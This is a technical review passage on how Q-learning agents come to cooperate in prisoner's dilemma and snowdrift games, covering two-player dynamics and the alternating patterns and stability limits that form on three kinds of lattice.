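Two learners can cooperate much of the time even if they have no state. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied a pair of such agents, each with one Q-value for cooperating and one for defecting. In the game, each player either keeps 2 dollars or puts them in a pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. With the payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, this is the strong prisoner's dilemma with b = (2 − g)/(2g − 2), which is 0.125 at g = 1.8.

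The cooperation arises because each agent updates its two entries at unequal rates. An agent that favours cooperation plays it with probability 1 − ε/2 and defects with probability ε/2, so at ε = 0.1 it updates one entry 19 times as often as the other. Suppose both agents favour cooperation. Their occasional defections earn high payoffs, and in time one agent's entry for defecting overtakes its entry for cooperating. It starts to defect, and the other soon follows, because cooperating against a defector earns little. Both now receive low payoffs, and their entries for defecting fall fast. Their entries for cooperating barely change, since neither agent cooperates often, and still reflect the payoffs from mutual cooperation. Cooperation soon looks better to both, and they return to it at nearly the same moment, so neither learns how badly it does against a steady defector.

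To analyse these cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza let the updates become very small and very frequent, which turns the random process into a smooth flow. If both agents start with the same values, the flow can come to rest on the boundary where the two entries are equal. The cycles have then shrunk to a single point, at which the agents divide their time between the two actions and cooperate at least half of it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived the same boundary equilibrium for the donation game, where a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. It exists if ε is below 1 minus the square root of the cost divided by the benefit. In the terms of the strong prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

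ε < 1 − √(b/(1 + b)),

and the tables favour cooperation for a share of the time equal to

½ + √((1 + b)(1 − ε)² − b) / (2(1 − ε)).

For b = 0.2, the limit on ε is 0.59, and the share is about 99% at ε = 0.1. Even at b = 1, the limit is 0.29, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 common in lattice studies.

Such high shares depend on the agents' initial Q-values. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium too, and the pair reaches the cooperative one only if these values are sufficiently optimistic. Banchio and Mantegazza set them higher than anything the agents could earn. Lattice models usually set them at 0 or between 0 and 1, although steady mutual cooperation may be worth 10 or 20. *Learned Collusion* (2023) found that two simple Q-learners cooperated only in short phases. These alternated with disorganised phases, which lasted long enough to lower the values of both actions and trap the pair in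 long spells of defection.

Geng and colleagues attribute the boundary equilibrium to too little exploration and biased estimates, since defection remains the better action throughout. A theorem of Banchio and Mantegazza supports this view. It shows that agents learn to play the dominant action, here defection, if they update all their Q-table entries at the same rate. An agent can update this way if it can work out what the other action would have earned. On a lattice, an agent that sees its neighbours' actions and knows the payoffs could calculate this, and better information would then reduce cooperation.

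The cycles probably also weaken on a lattice. Two players can return to cooperation together, but a lattice agent has four neighbours, each with three other neighbours. It will often return while some of its neighbours still defect, and so learn that cooperating with defectors gives a low payoff. Randomness can still help despite the extra links. Geng and colleagues found that learners in a public goods game reached cooperation sooner on sparser networks. They attribute this to noise, because agents that play fewer games between updates have more erratic estimates, which helps them escape defection.

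### What two players gain from observing each other

If players can see each other's last actions, cooperation can become a true best reply. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) covers two players whose state holds both last actions, which gives each player a Q-table with four states and eight entries. The players played the strong prisoner's dilemma with b = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, and the averages cover millions of rounds in each of 50 runs. At low α and high γ, the players cooperated most of the time. At high α and low γ, both defected. When both α and γ were low, some cooperation survived.

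In the cooperative region both players had learned win-stay, lose-shift: cooperate if the two last actions matched, defect if they differed. If one player defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. The defector has gained T − R once and then lost R − P once, a round later. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) shows that win-stay, lose-shift is the best reply to itself if

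γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

The condition is γ > b in the strong prisoner's dilemma and γ > T − 1 in the weak one. Below this limit, the best reply is to always defect.

The condition does not depend on α, yet in Ding and colleagues' two-player runs a high α destroyed cooperation even when γ was high. As memory weakened, the players began to tolerate each other's defections, cooperation became unstable, and permanent defection took over. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, offer a way to think about such losses. With constant exploration and learning rates, two players never settle permanently on one pair of strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time they spend in each pair. A strategy lasts longer if the best action's value is well above the other's, because chance fluctuations then seldom reverse the order. They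 compared these gaps for win-stay, lose-shift and for permanent defection to derive a boundary between cooperative and uncooperative settings. The boundary predicted their simulation results well, with macro F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The route from defection to cooperation is clearest when the two players are copies with the same Q-table, as in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023). Both begin by always defecting. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperating has the higher value. The players then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. During this phase, the value of defecting after mutual cooperation also falls, until continuing to cooperate has the higher value. The players have then learned win-stay, lose-shift. The proof relies on several assumptions, and in the paper's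 tests, dropping any one of three of them kept the players from learning this strategy.

Observing less can be better than observing the wrong information. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave two players a state containing one action and varied whose action it was, using the strong prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

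| What the players observe | Result |
|---|---|
| Each sees the opponent's last action | Unstable cooperation at small b, mutual defection at larger b |
| Each sees its own last action | Full cooperation up to b ≈ 0.22, then either full cooperation or full defection depending on the start, and only defection above b ≈ 0.32 |
| One sees its own last action, the other sees that same player's action | Jumps between full cooperation and full defection |

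Players who saw only the opponent's action behaved somewhat like tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, but they could not keep it up. Exploratory defections were rewarded, so one player began to exploit the other. The roles then reversed, and in the end neither cooperated. Geng and colleagues also found that learners do not settle on tit-for-tat, because the best reply to it is either to always cooperate or to always defect, depending on γ.

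The success of players who saw only their own actions is more surprising, because neither can reward or punish the other. While the opponent's table stays fixed, defecting earns b more in every round. Their cooperation must therefore rest on biased estimates, much like the boundary equilibrium. Its dependence on the starting values is consistent with this. To leave mutual defection, both players had to explore cooperation in the same round, which at ε = 0.01 happens about once in 40,000 rounds.

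On a lattice, the same accident has much less effect. With 10,000 agents on the von Neumann lattice, a pair of neighbours explores cooperation together about every other round. But at b = 0.2, if the pair is surrounded by defectors, each of the two earns (1 − 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.1 instead of the 1 they would earn playing alone, and each of the six neighbouring defectors earns 0.3. The two-state design that sustains cooperation between two players therefore does little to help lattice agents learn to cooperate.

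When both players saw only the action of the same player, M, cooperation rose and fell in a recurring pattern. The other player, Y, could defect without changing what either of them saw, so it exploited M, which kept cooperating for a while. Then M began to defect intermittently, which cut Y's gains until Y cooperated again. Each such episode also lowered M's value for cooperating after its own defection. Once M no longer cooperated after defecting, the next exploitation ended in mutual defection, and the pair needed another joint accident to recover. This arrangement still reached full cooperation about ten times faster than when each player saw only its own action, and for b above 0.26 it produced more cooperation on average.

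Neighbour-counting agents on a lattice have a harder task than any of these pairs, because they cannot punish one defector without also hurting the cooperators around them. Those cooperators then see their own counts drop and may defect in turn. Win-stay, lose-shift repairs a mistake between two players in two rounds, but agents on a lattice have no equally simple repair.

### Learning from the neighbours' payoffs

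Some models add the neighbours' earnings to what an agent knows. In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), agents on a square lattice have states that depend on their neighbours' strategies, and they also share information about their rewards. Cooperation rose significantly. At a suitable strength of sharing, cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard pattern, which is the opposite of a cluster because every cooperator has only defectors for neighbours.

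One possible reason is that sharing changes the game. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus a fraction w of what its opponent earns from their game. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector is worth wT and defecting against one is worth 0, so cooperation is the better reply. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth T and cooperating is worth 1 + w, so defection is better as long as w < T − 1. In that range the agents are in effect playing the snowdrift game, which would explain the chessboard. With T = 1.4 the range is 0 < w < 0.4. The strong prisoner's dilemma has no such range, because defection is the better reply to both actions when w is below b/(1 + b) and cooperation is the better reply to both when w is above it.

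Changing the reward can also help agents cooperate when they observe only themselves. Fan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*, kept the self-regarding state and included a social payoff in the reward. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) adds the agent's reputation to the reward, and *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) sets the weight of the neighbours' average payoff in the reward according to the neighbourhood's reputation.

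## Snowdrift game: the patterns that form on three lattices

In the snowdrift game, Q-learners form alternating patterns without the shared rewards that produced a chessboard pattern in Yang and colleagues' study of the prisoner's dilemma. The shape of these patterns depends on the lattice.

### One experiment on three lattices

Ding and colleagues posted their study as a preprint on 24 January 2024. They ran the same model on all three lattices, with 10,000 agents that observed their own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours. On each lattice they varied b from 0 to 1 for several pairs of α and γ, with both parameters ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

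Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison in 2025 or 2026. Ku and colleagues vary the neighbourhood, but in the prisoner's dilemma. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 study, describes no later version of the comparison. The lattice comparison for Q-learners therefore comes from one group's simulations at one population size, though models with simpler rules produce several of the same patterns.

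On every lattice, cooperation falls as b rises, but not evenly. The curves of f_C have flat stretches where b hardly matters, and lattices with more neighbours have more of these stretches. The learning rate α shifts them more than the discount factor does. A high α generally makes them narrower and the cooperation level within them more erratic.

### The pattern behind each flat stretch

Snapshots of the lattice show why the flat stretches occur. Most agents belong to anti-coordinated domains, in which one small block of actions, the unit cell, repeats. A small change in b moves the edges of the domains but doesn't change the pattern inside them, so the cooperation level stays close to the share of cooperators in the unit cell.

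Ding and colleagues found one unit cell on the von Neumann lattice, two on the triangular lattice and three on the Moore lattice. The ratios below are of cooperators to defectors. In the triangular drawings, an agent's six neighbours are the ones directly above, below, left and right of it, plus the ones to its upper left and lower right.

```
von Neumann 1:1    triangular 2:1     triangular 1:2
C D C D C D        D C C D C C        C D D C D D
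D C D C D C        C C D C C D        D D C D D C
C D C D C D        C D C C D C        D C D D C D
D C D C D C        D C C D C C        C D D C D D

Moore 3:1          Moore 1:1          Moore 1:3
D C D C D C        D D D D D D        C D C D C D
C C C C C C        C C C C C C        D D D D D D
D C D C D C        D D D D D D        C D C D C D
C C C C C C        C C C C C C        D D D D D D
```

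The table gives the cooperation level of each pattern and the range of b in which it dominates, calculated from Ding and colleagues' stability conditions. The last column gives the average payoff per neighbour if the pattern covers the whole lattice and no agent explores.

| Pattern | f_C | Range of b at α = 0.1 | Range of b at α = 0.5 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 1 | 0.14 to 1 | 1 |
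| Triangular 2:1 | 0.67 | 0.02 to 0.51 | 0.09 to 0.55 | 1 |
| Triangular 1:2 | 0.33 | 0.53 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Moore 3:1 | 0.75 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 1 |
| Moore 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Moore 1:3 | 0.25 | 0.77 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.50 |

Below the lowest range on each lattice, most agents cooperate and there is hardly any regular pattern.

The flat stretches form a staircase around the line 1 − b, which is the equilibrium share of cooperators in a mixed population. The steps follow this line more closely when agents have more neighbours. At b = 0.9, a mixed population would have 10% cooperators, while the patterns have 25% on the Moore lattice, 33% on the triangular and 50% on the von Neumann. At b = 0.2 the order reverses, and the von Neumann lattice has the least cooperation.

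Only pairs of neighbouring defectors lower the average payoff. The checkerboard on the von Neumann lattice has none, but the patterns on the other two lattices contain many at high b. At b = 0.9, the average payoff per neighbour on the Moore lattice is half that on the von Neumann lattice.

None of these patterns has a block of cooperators next to a block of defectors. Such blocks would not last among learners, because an agent deep inside either block would earn more by switching. In the triangular 2:1 pattern, the cooperators all connect into one honeycomb net, but each cooperator has three defectors among its six neighbours.

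Like f_C, a count of how many agents cooperate steadily cannot distinguish alternation from blocks. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) reports a checkerboard-like structure in a model with reputation. It separates agents that cooperated in at least half of the last 5,000 steps from those that did so less often. The paper points out that this split does not show where the two groups sit, so it also measures correlations between nearest neighbours.

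### How frustrated agents choose

An agent with n cooperators among its k neighbours gains k(1 − b) − n in total by cooperating instead of defecting. The sign of this gain determines the agent's best reply, and the best replies determine how many patterns each lattice has. On the von Neumann lattice, every agent in a checkerboard plays its best reply whatever the value of b, so one pattern covers the whole range.

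On the triangular lattice, only a third of the agents can differ from all six neighbours. In the 2:1 pattern these are isolated defectors, each inside a ring of six cooperators. The other two thirds are frustrated, meaning that each has three cooperating and three defecting neighbours and so plays the same action as half of them. A frustrated agent's gain from cooperating is 6(1 − b) − 3 = 3 − 6b. Below b = 0.5 this is positive, so the frustrated agents cooperate, which gives the 2:1 pattern. Above b = 0.5 it is negative, so they defect and the isolated agents are cooperators instead.

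The Moore lattice has three patterns because its frustrated agents switch in two stages. In the 3:1 pattern, a cooperator between two defectors in the same row has six cooperating neighbours, so it gains from cooperating only if 8(1 − b) > 6, or b < 0.25. Above that, if all such cooperators switch, their rows fill with defectors and the pattern becomes stripes. Each cooperator in a stripe has two cooperating neighbours, so cooperating gives it the higher payoff until b = 0.75. Beyond that, every second cooperator in the stripe can gain by defecting, leaving the others as the isolated cooperators of the 1:3 pattern.

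These thresholds, 0.5 on the triangular lattice and 0.25 and 0.75 on the Moore lattice, apply to agents that compare immediate payoffs and have no memory. Learning raises them slightly, by an amount that grows with α.

According to *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015), Wannier first described frustration, for a magnet on a triangular lattice. Frustration can leave a very large number of arrangements equally good. In the snowdrift game, this happens on the triangular lattice at b = 0.5, where a frustrated agent gains nothing by switching actions. All arrangements in which no three neighbours in a triangle take the same action are then equally good, so no regular pattern has an advantage. Moving b away from 0.5 acts like a magnetic field that favours one of the two actions.

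Amaral, Perc and colleagues (2017) caution in *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* that the analogy with magnets is not exact, because no magnet has energies ranked in the order of the snowdrift payoffs. This matters little for agents that only compare their own two actions, since their choice depends on the difference between two payoffs, not the full ranking.

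Their simulations provide independent evidence for the triangular patterns. Agents on a lattice of 100 by 100 sites had no Q-tables or memory and followed the logit rule, under which an agent compares its payoff with what it would earn by switching and usually takes the better option. In the snowdrift region of the triangular lattice, cooperation settled at about 0.65 on one side of the line S = T − 1 (b = 0.5) and about 0.35 on the other, close to the 2/3 and 1/3 of the two honeycomb patterns. On the square lattice with four neighbours, cooperation was 0.5 throughout the region and the pattern was a static checkerboard. When agents imitated their neighbours instead, the two lattices gave nearly the same results. The patterns thus depend on agents comparing their own options, as they do under both the logit rule and Q-learning.

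### Walls, disorder and coexisting patterns

From a random start, ordering begins in many places at once, so the lattice forms several domains rather than one perfect pattern. A checkerboard has two versions, depending on whether cooperators take the black or white squares. The triangular patterns have three versions each, and the Moore patterns have four. Where domains with different versions meet, some neighbours inevitably play the same action, and these agents form a domain wall.

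Some walls may be unavoidable. Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues point out in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* that a repeating block fits a lattice with joined edges only if the length of each side is a multiple of the block's. The triangular patterns repeat every three sites, so if the 10,000 agents sit on a square of 100 by 100 sites, one unbroken triangular pattern cannot fit, because 100 is not a multiple of 3. Checkerboards and the Moore patterns repeat every two sites, so they would fit.

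Besides the thin walls, Ding and colleagues saw whole regions with no repeating pattern. These appear mainly where one flat stretch ends and the next begins. On the triangular lattice with α and γ both at 0.1, the snapshots show the 2:1 pattern at b = 0.2 and the 1:2 pattern at b = 0.9. At b = 0.52 the lattice contains domains of both, with disordered regions between them. The near-tie between cooperating and defecting for frustrated agents probably contributes to this disorder.

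Under Ding and colleagues' conditions, each pattern in such a mixed range withstands only some of the agents' exploratory moves. The range's width is α/(k − α). With α = 0.1, this is about 0.017 on the triangular lattice and 0.013 on the Moore lattice. With α = 0.5, the widths are about 0.09 and 0.07. As b rises through a mixed range, domains of the second pattern gradually replace those of the first.

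The overall cooperation level, f_C, is the average over these regions, weighted by area. For example, if 2:1 domains cover 60% of a triangular lattice, 1:2 domains cover 20%, and walls and disordered regions in which half the agents cooperate cover the rest, then f_C is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.57. A level between two flat stretches can therefore come from a mixture of patterns, without any new pattern.

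Flat stretches also appeared when Ding and colleagues gave each agent four random neighbours instead of placing it on a lattice, as long as the learning rate was low. They infer from the shape of the curve that anti-coordination occurs there too, which is reasonable, though a cooperation curve is weaker evidence than a snapshot.

### How domains grow

Ding and colleagues compare the formation of domains to crystallisation. Small ordered patches, or nuclei, must first appear by chance and then outgrow the disorder around them. On the triangular lattice with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, they found that this process depended on b. In the range of b with a single pattern, nuclei appeared across the lattice, expanded and merged until that pattern dominated. In a mixed range, disordered regions kept the growing domains apart. At very low values of b, where no pattern is stable, nearly all the nuclei died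 out.

Ding and colleagues report power laws in domain size at eight values of b close to the boundaries between these regimes, with α and γ both at 0.5. One value was on the von Neumann lattice (b = 0.143), three were on the triangular lattice (0.09, 0.58 and 0.62), and four were on the Moore lattice (0.305, 0.334, 0.82 and 0.8665). The power laws fit the suspicion that the transitions are continuous, and so do their exponents. For a given lattice and α, the exponent mostly stayed the same when γ changed, and exponents in physical systems near a continuous transition are likewise insensitive to many details.

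This is suggestive but not decisive, because a power law may mean only that domains have begun to link up across the lattice, as randomly occupied sites do at the percolation threshold. That could happen whether the cooperation level changes smoothly or jumps. On a single lattice size, a small jump is also hard to distinguish from a steep slope. Ding and colleagues leave runs on larger and larger lattices for later work. Those runs would show whether the change sharpens into a jump or follows the scaling laws of a continuous transition.

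### Best replies without Q-tables

Earlier models whose agents respond to their own payoffs without Q-tables show how much of this the lattice alone produces. In the model by Sysi-Aho and colleagues, myopic agents check one at a time whether the opposite action would earn more against their neighbours' current actions, and if so they switch with a fixed probability. On a 100 by 100 Moore lattice, cooperation settled at about 0.7 for b = 0.2 and about 0.3 for b = 0.8, near the 0.75 and 0.25 of the Q-learners' patterns. The switching probability affected only how fast cooperation settled, and the researchers saw no oscillations.

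Myopic best replies do not determine the pattern completely. For b below 1/8 on the Moore lattice, they require a defector to have eight cooperating neighbours and a cooperator to have at most seven. A repeated 2 × 2 block with one defector satisfies both conditions and gives a cooperation level of 3/4. A repeated 3 × 3 block with a defector in the centre also satisfies them and gives 8/9. Sysi-Aho and colleagues worked out such lower and upper limits for each eighth of the range of b. The cooperation levels of the three Moore patterns fall within these limits in all eight intervals.

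Ding and colleagues' conditions imply that the 3 × 3 block should also be stable among learners with α = 0.1 for b up to about 0.13. They report only the 2 × 2 block, perhaps because the way domains form favours it.

The myopic agents' curve has a step at every multiple of 1/8, whereas the learners' three patterns produce only three flat stretches. Exploration is one likely reason for the difference. Myopic agents stop changing as soon as none of them can gain by switching, even if their arrangement has many flaws. Q-learners keep disturbing their surroundings by exploring, so weak arrangements can break up and regular ones can spread.

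In *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks*, Wang, Ren and colleagues gave agents a memory of M records. After each round, an agent works out which action would have earned a higher payoff against its neighbours and records it. It cooperates in the next round with a probability equal to the share of "cooperate" among its last M records. With 10,000 agents, the cooperation curve had four steps for four neighbours, with sudden drops at multiples of 1/4, and eight steps for eight neighbours, with sudden drops at multiples of 1/8. The drops came at the same points whatever the value of M.

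With four neighbours, the snapshots for b below 0.25 show a chessboard crossed by lines of cooperators. Between 0.25 and 0.5, defectors break these lines in places. Above 0.5, the same patterns appear with cooperators and defectors swapped. With eight neighbours, the pattern between 0.375 and 0.5 resembles a labyrinth.

Ding and colleagues contrast these sudden drops with the continuous transitions they suspect in their own model. The transitions plausibly differ because an agent in Wang and colleagues' model records only which action was better, so nothing changes until b crosses a threshold that reverses the comparison. A Q-table instead stores how much each action is worth, which varies smoothly with b. At low α, however, the learners' mixed ranges are so narrow that the two kinds of change would look much alike on a graph.

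Wang and colleagues' agents do not always settle. With M = 1, each agent plays whatever would have been best in the last round. When a group of neighbours all defect, each would have done better by cooperating, so they all cooperate in the next round. Defecting would then have been better, so they all switch back. Large areas flip back and forth indefinitely, and the cooperation level swings with them. Alternation in space therefore requires some memory or some difference in timing, so that neighbours don't all switch at once.

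### Oscillations when everyone meets everyone

Q-learners themselves can oscillate in the snowdrift game. *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies 10,000 of them without a lattice. In each round, one randomly chosen agent plays against all the others. Only that agent explores and updates its table, while the others follow theirs. An agent's state is its own last action. The payoffs are R = 6, S = b, T = 6 + b and P = 2, with b between 2 and 6, so this b is not the dilemma strength used on the lattices.

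Cooperation stays for a while near the level at which both actions give the same payoff. It then rises sharply and slowly returns, and the cycle repeats. Because each burst lifts cooperation above this equilibrium, its average over time is slightly higher than in the traditional model without learning.

The next burst becomes possible during the quiet phase, when both actions have the same payoff and the entries in each row of an agent's Q-table draw closer together. A slightly unexpected payoff can then reverse their order. If by chance a few more agents cooperate, the payoffs of both actions rise. An agent that explores its less-used action then receives more than its table predicts for the usual one, and it may switch. With these payoffs, defectors outnumber cooperators at equilibrium, so more agents switch from defection to cooperation than the reverse. This raises payoffs further and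 leads more agents to switch. Defection now has a higher payoff than cooperation, but agents with a long memory relearn this slowly, which explains the slow return.

The effects of the learning parameters on the cycle are consistent with this account. A higher γ makes the bursts larger and less frequent, while a higher α makes them smaller and more frequent. More exploration makes them larger and more frequent. With γ = 0, noise hides the cycle. The oscillation fades as the equilibrium share of cooperators approaches one half, and it becomes irregular when the payoffs put that share above one half.

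An ordered lattice lacks the starting condition for these bursts because its agents are not indifferent between the two actions. In a checkerboard at b = 0.4, a cooperator earns 0.6 per neighbour and would earn nothing by defecting, while a defector earns 1.4 per neighbour and would earn 1 by cooperating. The gaps between their Q-table entries therefore persist. Because its neighbours are fixed, each agent can specialise in the action that suits them, whereas all agents in a mixed population face the same crowd. The lattice agents closest to indifference are the frustrated ones near b = 0.5 on the triangular lattice, and their patterns give way to disorder.

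The two studies differ in more than the lattice, so comparing them cannot establish that the lattice alone prevents oscillation. Zhang and colleagues' agents observe only their own last action and learn one at a time, whereas Ding and colleagues' agents also count their cooperating neighbours and learn at the same time. Simulating a lattice whose agents observe only their own last action, or a mixed population whose agents observe the number of cooperators, would help separate these causes.

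## Snowdrift game: why the patterns survive exploration, and when they fail

An alternating pattern lasts only if each agent keeps preferring its current action. That depends on the gap between the two entries in one row of its Q-table. When a neighbour explores, the agent's payoff changes for a round and one of the two entries moves. If the entry moves by more than the gap, the preference flips. Ding and colleagues used this comparison to calculate where each pattern should be stable. Their predictions match most of their simulations but fail when agents learn very fast and when far-sighted agents play at high b.

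### From one random move to a condition on b

Suppose that a pattern has already formed. Each agent has k neighbours, of whom m cooperate if the agent is a cooperator and n cooperate if it is a defector. In the checkerboard, for example, m = 0 and n = 4. With x cooperating neighbours, an agent's average payoff per neighbour is

c(x) = 1 − b + bx/k if it cooperates,

d(x) = (1 + b)x/k if it defects.

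When payoffs are steady, the cooperator's entry for cooperating settles at V_C = c(m)/(1 − γ), and the defector's entry for defecting settles at V_D = d(n)/(1 − γ).

Each agent also has an entry for the action it normally avoids. If the cooperator defects once by accident and then goes back to cooperating, it earns d(m) in that round and its usual payoff afterwards, so its entry for defecting is d(m) + γV_C. Since V_C equals c(m) + γV_C, the gap between the two entries is c(m) − d(m). The same reasoning gives the defector a gap of d(n) − c(n). The discount factor cancels because the two choices lead to different payoffs in only one round.

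A slip is a single exploratory move against an agent's own table. If a cooperator next to the defector slips and defects for one round, the defector earns d(n − 1) instead of d(n), a loss of (1 + b)/k. Ding and colleagues assume that the old arrangement returns in the next round (1-step recovery), so the defector's expected future is unchanged. Its entry for defecting therefore falls by a share α of the loss, or α(1 + b)/k. If instead a defector next to the cooperator slips and cooperates for one round, the cooperator earns b/k more, and its entry for cooperating rises by αb/k.

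Neither agent changes its preference as long as

d(n) − c(n) ≥ α(1 + b)/k and c(m) − d(m) + αb/k ≥ 0.

Solving both for b gives the condition of Ding and colleagues:

(k − n + α)/(k − α) ≤ b ≤ (k − m)/(k − α).

The lower limit comes from the defector and the upper limit from the cooperator.

On a von Neumann lattice in a checkerboard pattern, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a defector earns 1.2 per neighbour. Its Q-table entry for defecting is 1.2/0.9 = 1.333, and its entry for cooperating is 1 + 0.1 × 1.333 = 1.133. If one neighbour defects while exploring, the defector's reward drops to 0.9 and its entry for defecting falls to 0.5 × 1.333 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.133) = 1.183. This is still above 1.133, so the agent keeps defecting. At b = 0.1, the gap between the entries is only 0.1 and the same exploratory move lowers the entry for defecting by 0.1375, so the agent starts to cooperate. Raising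 γ to 0.9 at b = 0.2 changes the entries to 12 and 11.8, and the exploratory move lowers the first to 11.85, which leaves the same margin of 0.05 as at γ = 0.1.

A flip does lasting damage because the agent stops choosing the action whose Q-value has just fallen, except when it explores, so it rarely updates that value. With ε = 0.01, it tries the action only about once in every 200 visits to that state.

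Recovery in one round also depends on agents not responding to a slip as if it were permanent. At b = 0.2, the defector in the example now observes three cooperating neighbours instead of four. If this were permanent, cooperating would be its better reply, because 3/4 is below 1 − b = 0.8. It still defects, because it learned its Q-table row for three cooperating neighbours from earlier slips, after which the fourth neighbour returned to cooperating.

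The condition covers the effect of a single slip, so it does not include the exploration rate. This is reasonable at ε = 0.01, where a defector with eight cooperating neighbours sees two or more of them slip together about once in 1,450 rounds. At ε = 0.1, this would happen about once in 17 rounds. Two simultaneous slips effectively double α in the defector's limit, which would raise the limit from 0.143 to 0.333 on the von Neumann lattice at α = 0.5. Ding and colleagues kept ε at 0.01 in all their runs, so how much exploration the patterns can survive is an open question.

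### Best replies at low learning rates

As α approaches 0, the condition becomes

1 − n/k ≤ b ≤ 1 − m/k.

In the snowdrift game, an agent's best reply changes when the share of its neighbours that cooperate is 1 − b, so the two inequalities mean that every agent already plays its best reply. The myopic agents of Sysi-Aho and colleagues use the same threshold. Wang and colleagues derive it for their memory-based agents by setting the payoffs of cooperation and defection equal, which gives b = (k − m)/k when m of an agent's k neighbours cooperate.

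These thresholds do not depend on memory length, whereas the Q-learners' thresholds shift with α. This is probably because Wang and colleagues' agents compare both actions against the same neighbours. A Q-learner updates only the entry for the action it took, so an unexpected payoff changes one entry and not the other.

With this one-sided updating, a positive α tightens the defector's condition but loosens the cooperator's. A cooperating neighbour's slip lowers the defector's Q-value for defecting, while a defecting neighbour's slip raises the cooperator's Q-value for cooperating. If agents instead updated both entries with what each action would have earned, both conditions would tighten, to b ≥ 1 − (n − α)/k for the defector and b ≤ 1 − (m + α)/k for the cooperator.

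The loosened upper limit is open to doubt, because it applies just after the cooperator has had a pleasant surprise. Without a surprise, the cooperator prefers cooperating only up to b = 1 − m/k. An unpleasant surprise, in which a cooperating neighbour defects for a round, lowers the cooperator's entry by αb/k and the limit to (k − m)/(k + α). Ding and colleagues do not test slips by neighbours of the agent's own type. For the frustrated cooperators in the triangular 2:1 pattern, where m = 3, the limit at α = 0.5 is 0.545 after a pleasant surprise, 0.5 without a surprise and 0.462 after an unpleasant one.

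### Calculated and simulated limits

A pattern's stability depends on the agents that are first to prefer switching actions. In the 3:1 pattern on the Moore lattice, these are the cooperators with six cooperating neighbours rather than those with four, so m = 6. In the 1:3 pattern, defectors have two or four cooperating neighbours, and as b falls those with two are the first to prefer cooperating, so n = 2. Each of the other patterns has only one kind of cooperator and one kind of defector.

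The table gives the limits for α = 0.5 and the values of b at which Ding and colleagues measured domain sizes near each limit, using α = γ = 0.5.

| Pattern | m | n | Lower limit | Simulated near it | Upper limit | Simulated near it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann 1:1 | 0 | 4 | 0.143 | 0.143 | none below 1 | – |
| Triangular 2:1 | 3 | 6 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.545 | 0.58 |
| Triangular 1:2 | 0 | 3 | 0.636 | 0.62 | none below 1 | – |
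| Moore 3:1 | 6 | 8 | 0.067 | – | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Moore 1:1 | 2 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.800 | 0.82 |
| Moore 1:3 | 0 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.8665 | none below 1 | – |

The counts agree with the unit cells. In the 3:1 cell, for example, the three cooperators have two, two and four defecting neighbours, a total of eight links, which matches the single defector's eight cooperating neighbours. The predicted range limits depend heavily on which agents are taken as the most exposed. Using the cooperators with m = 4 and the defectors with n = 4 would put the end of the 3:1 range at 0.533 and the start of the 1:3 range at 0.6, far from the simulated values of 0.305 and 0.8665.

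Four of the five lower limits agree with the simulated points to within 0.001, and the fifth, on the triangular lattice, is off by 0.016. The upper limits fit less well, with all three simulated points lying above the calculated values, by 0.035, 0.038 and 0.020. Ding and colleagues describe all the points as close to the limits and do not discuss the differences.

If large domains really broke up at these points, the patterns outlast even the loosened limit, and the stricter versions of the cooperator's condition miss the breakup points by more. One possible reason is that frustrated cooperators are neighbours of one another. On the triangular lattice at b = 0.56, a frustrated cooperator with three cooperating neighbours would gain 0.06 per neighbour by defecting. If it defects, each of those three has only two cooperating neighbours left and earns about 0.11 more per neighbour by cooperating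 than by defecting. One agent's defection thus keeps three others cooperating, and the pattern can collect many flaws before it breaks up.

Ding and colleagues also drew the calculated limits over maps of the simulated cooperation level for all values of α and b, at γ = 0.5. The edges of the flat regions broadly follow these lines on all three lattices. The 1:3 pattern on the Moore lattice is the most vulnerable to a high α, as its calculated range narrows from 0.23 at α = 0.1 to 0.03 at α = 0.9.

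### Half-stable patterns between the ranges

On the triangular and Moore lattices, there is a gap between the ranges of successive patterns. The frustrated cooperators of one pattern have the same number of cooperating neighbours as the frustrated defectors of the next, which is three on the triangular lattice and six or two on the Moore lattice. Because n for the second pattern therefore equals m for the first, the gap runs from (k − m)/(k − α) to (k − m + α)/(k − α). This gap is the mixed range, which is why its width is α/(k − α).

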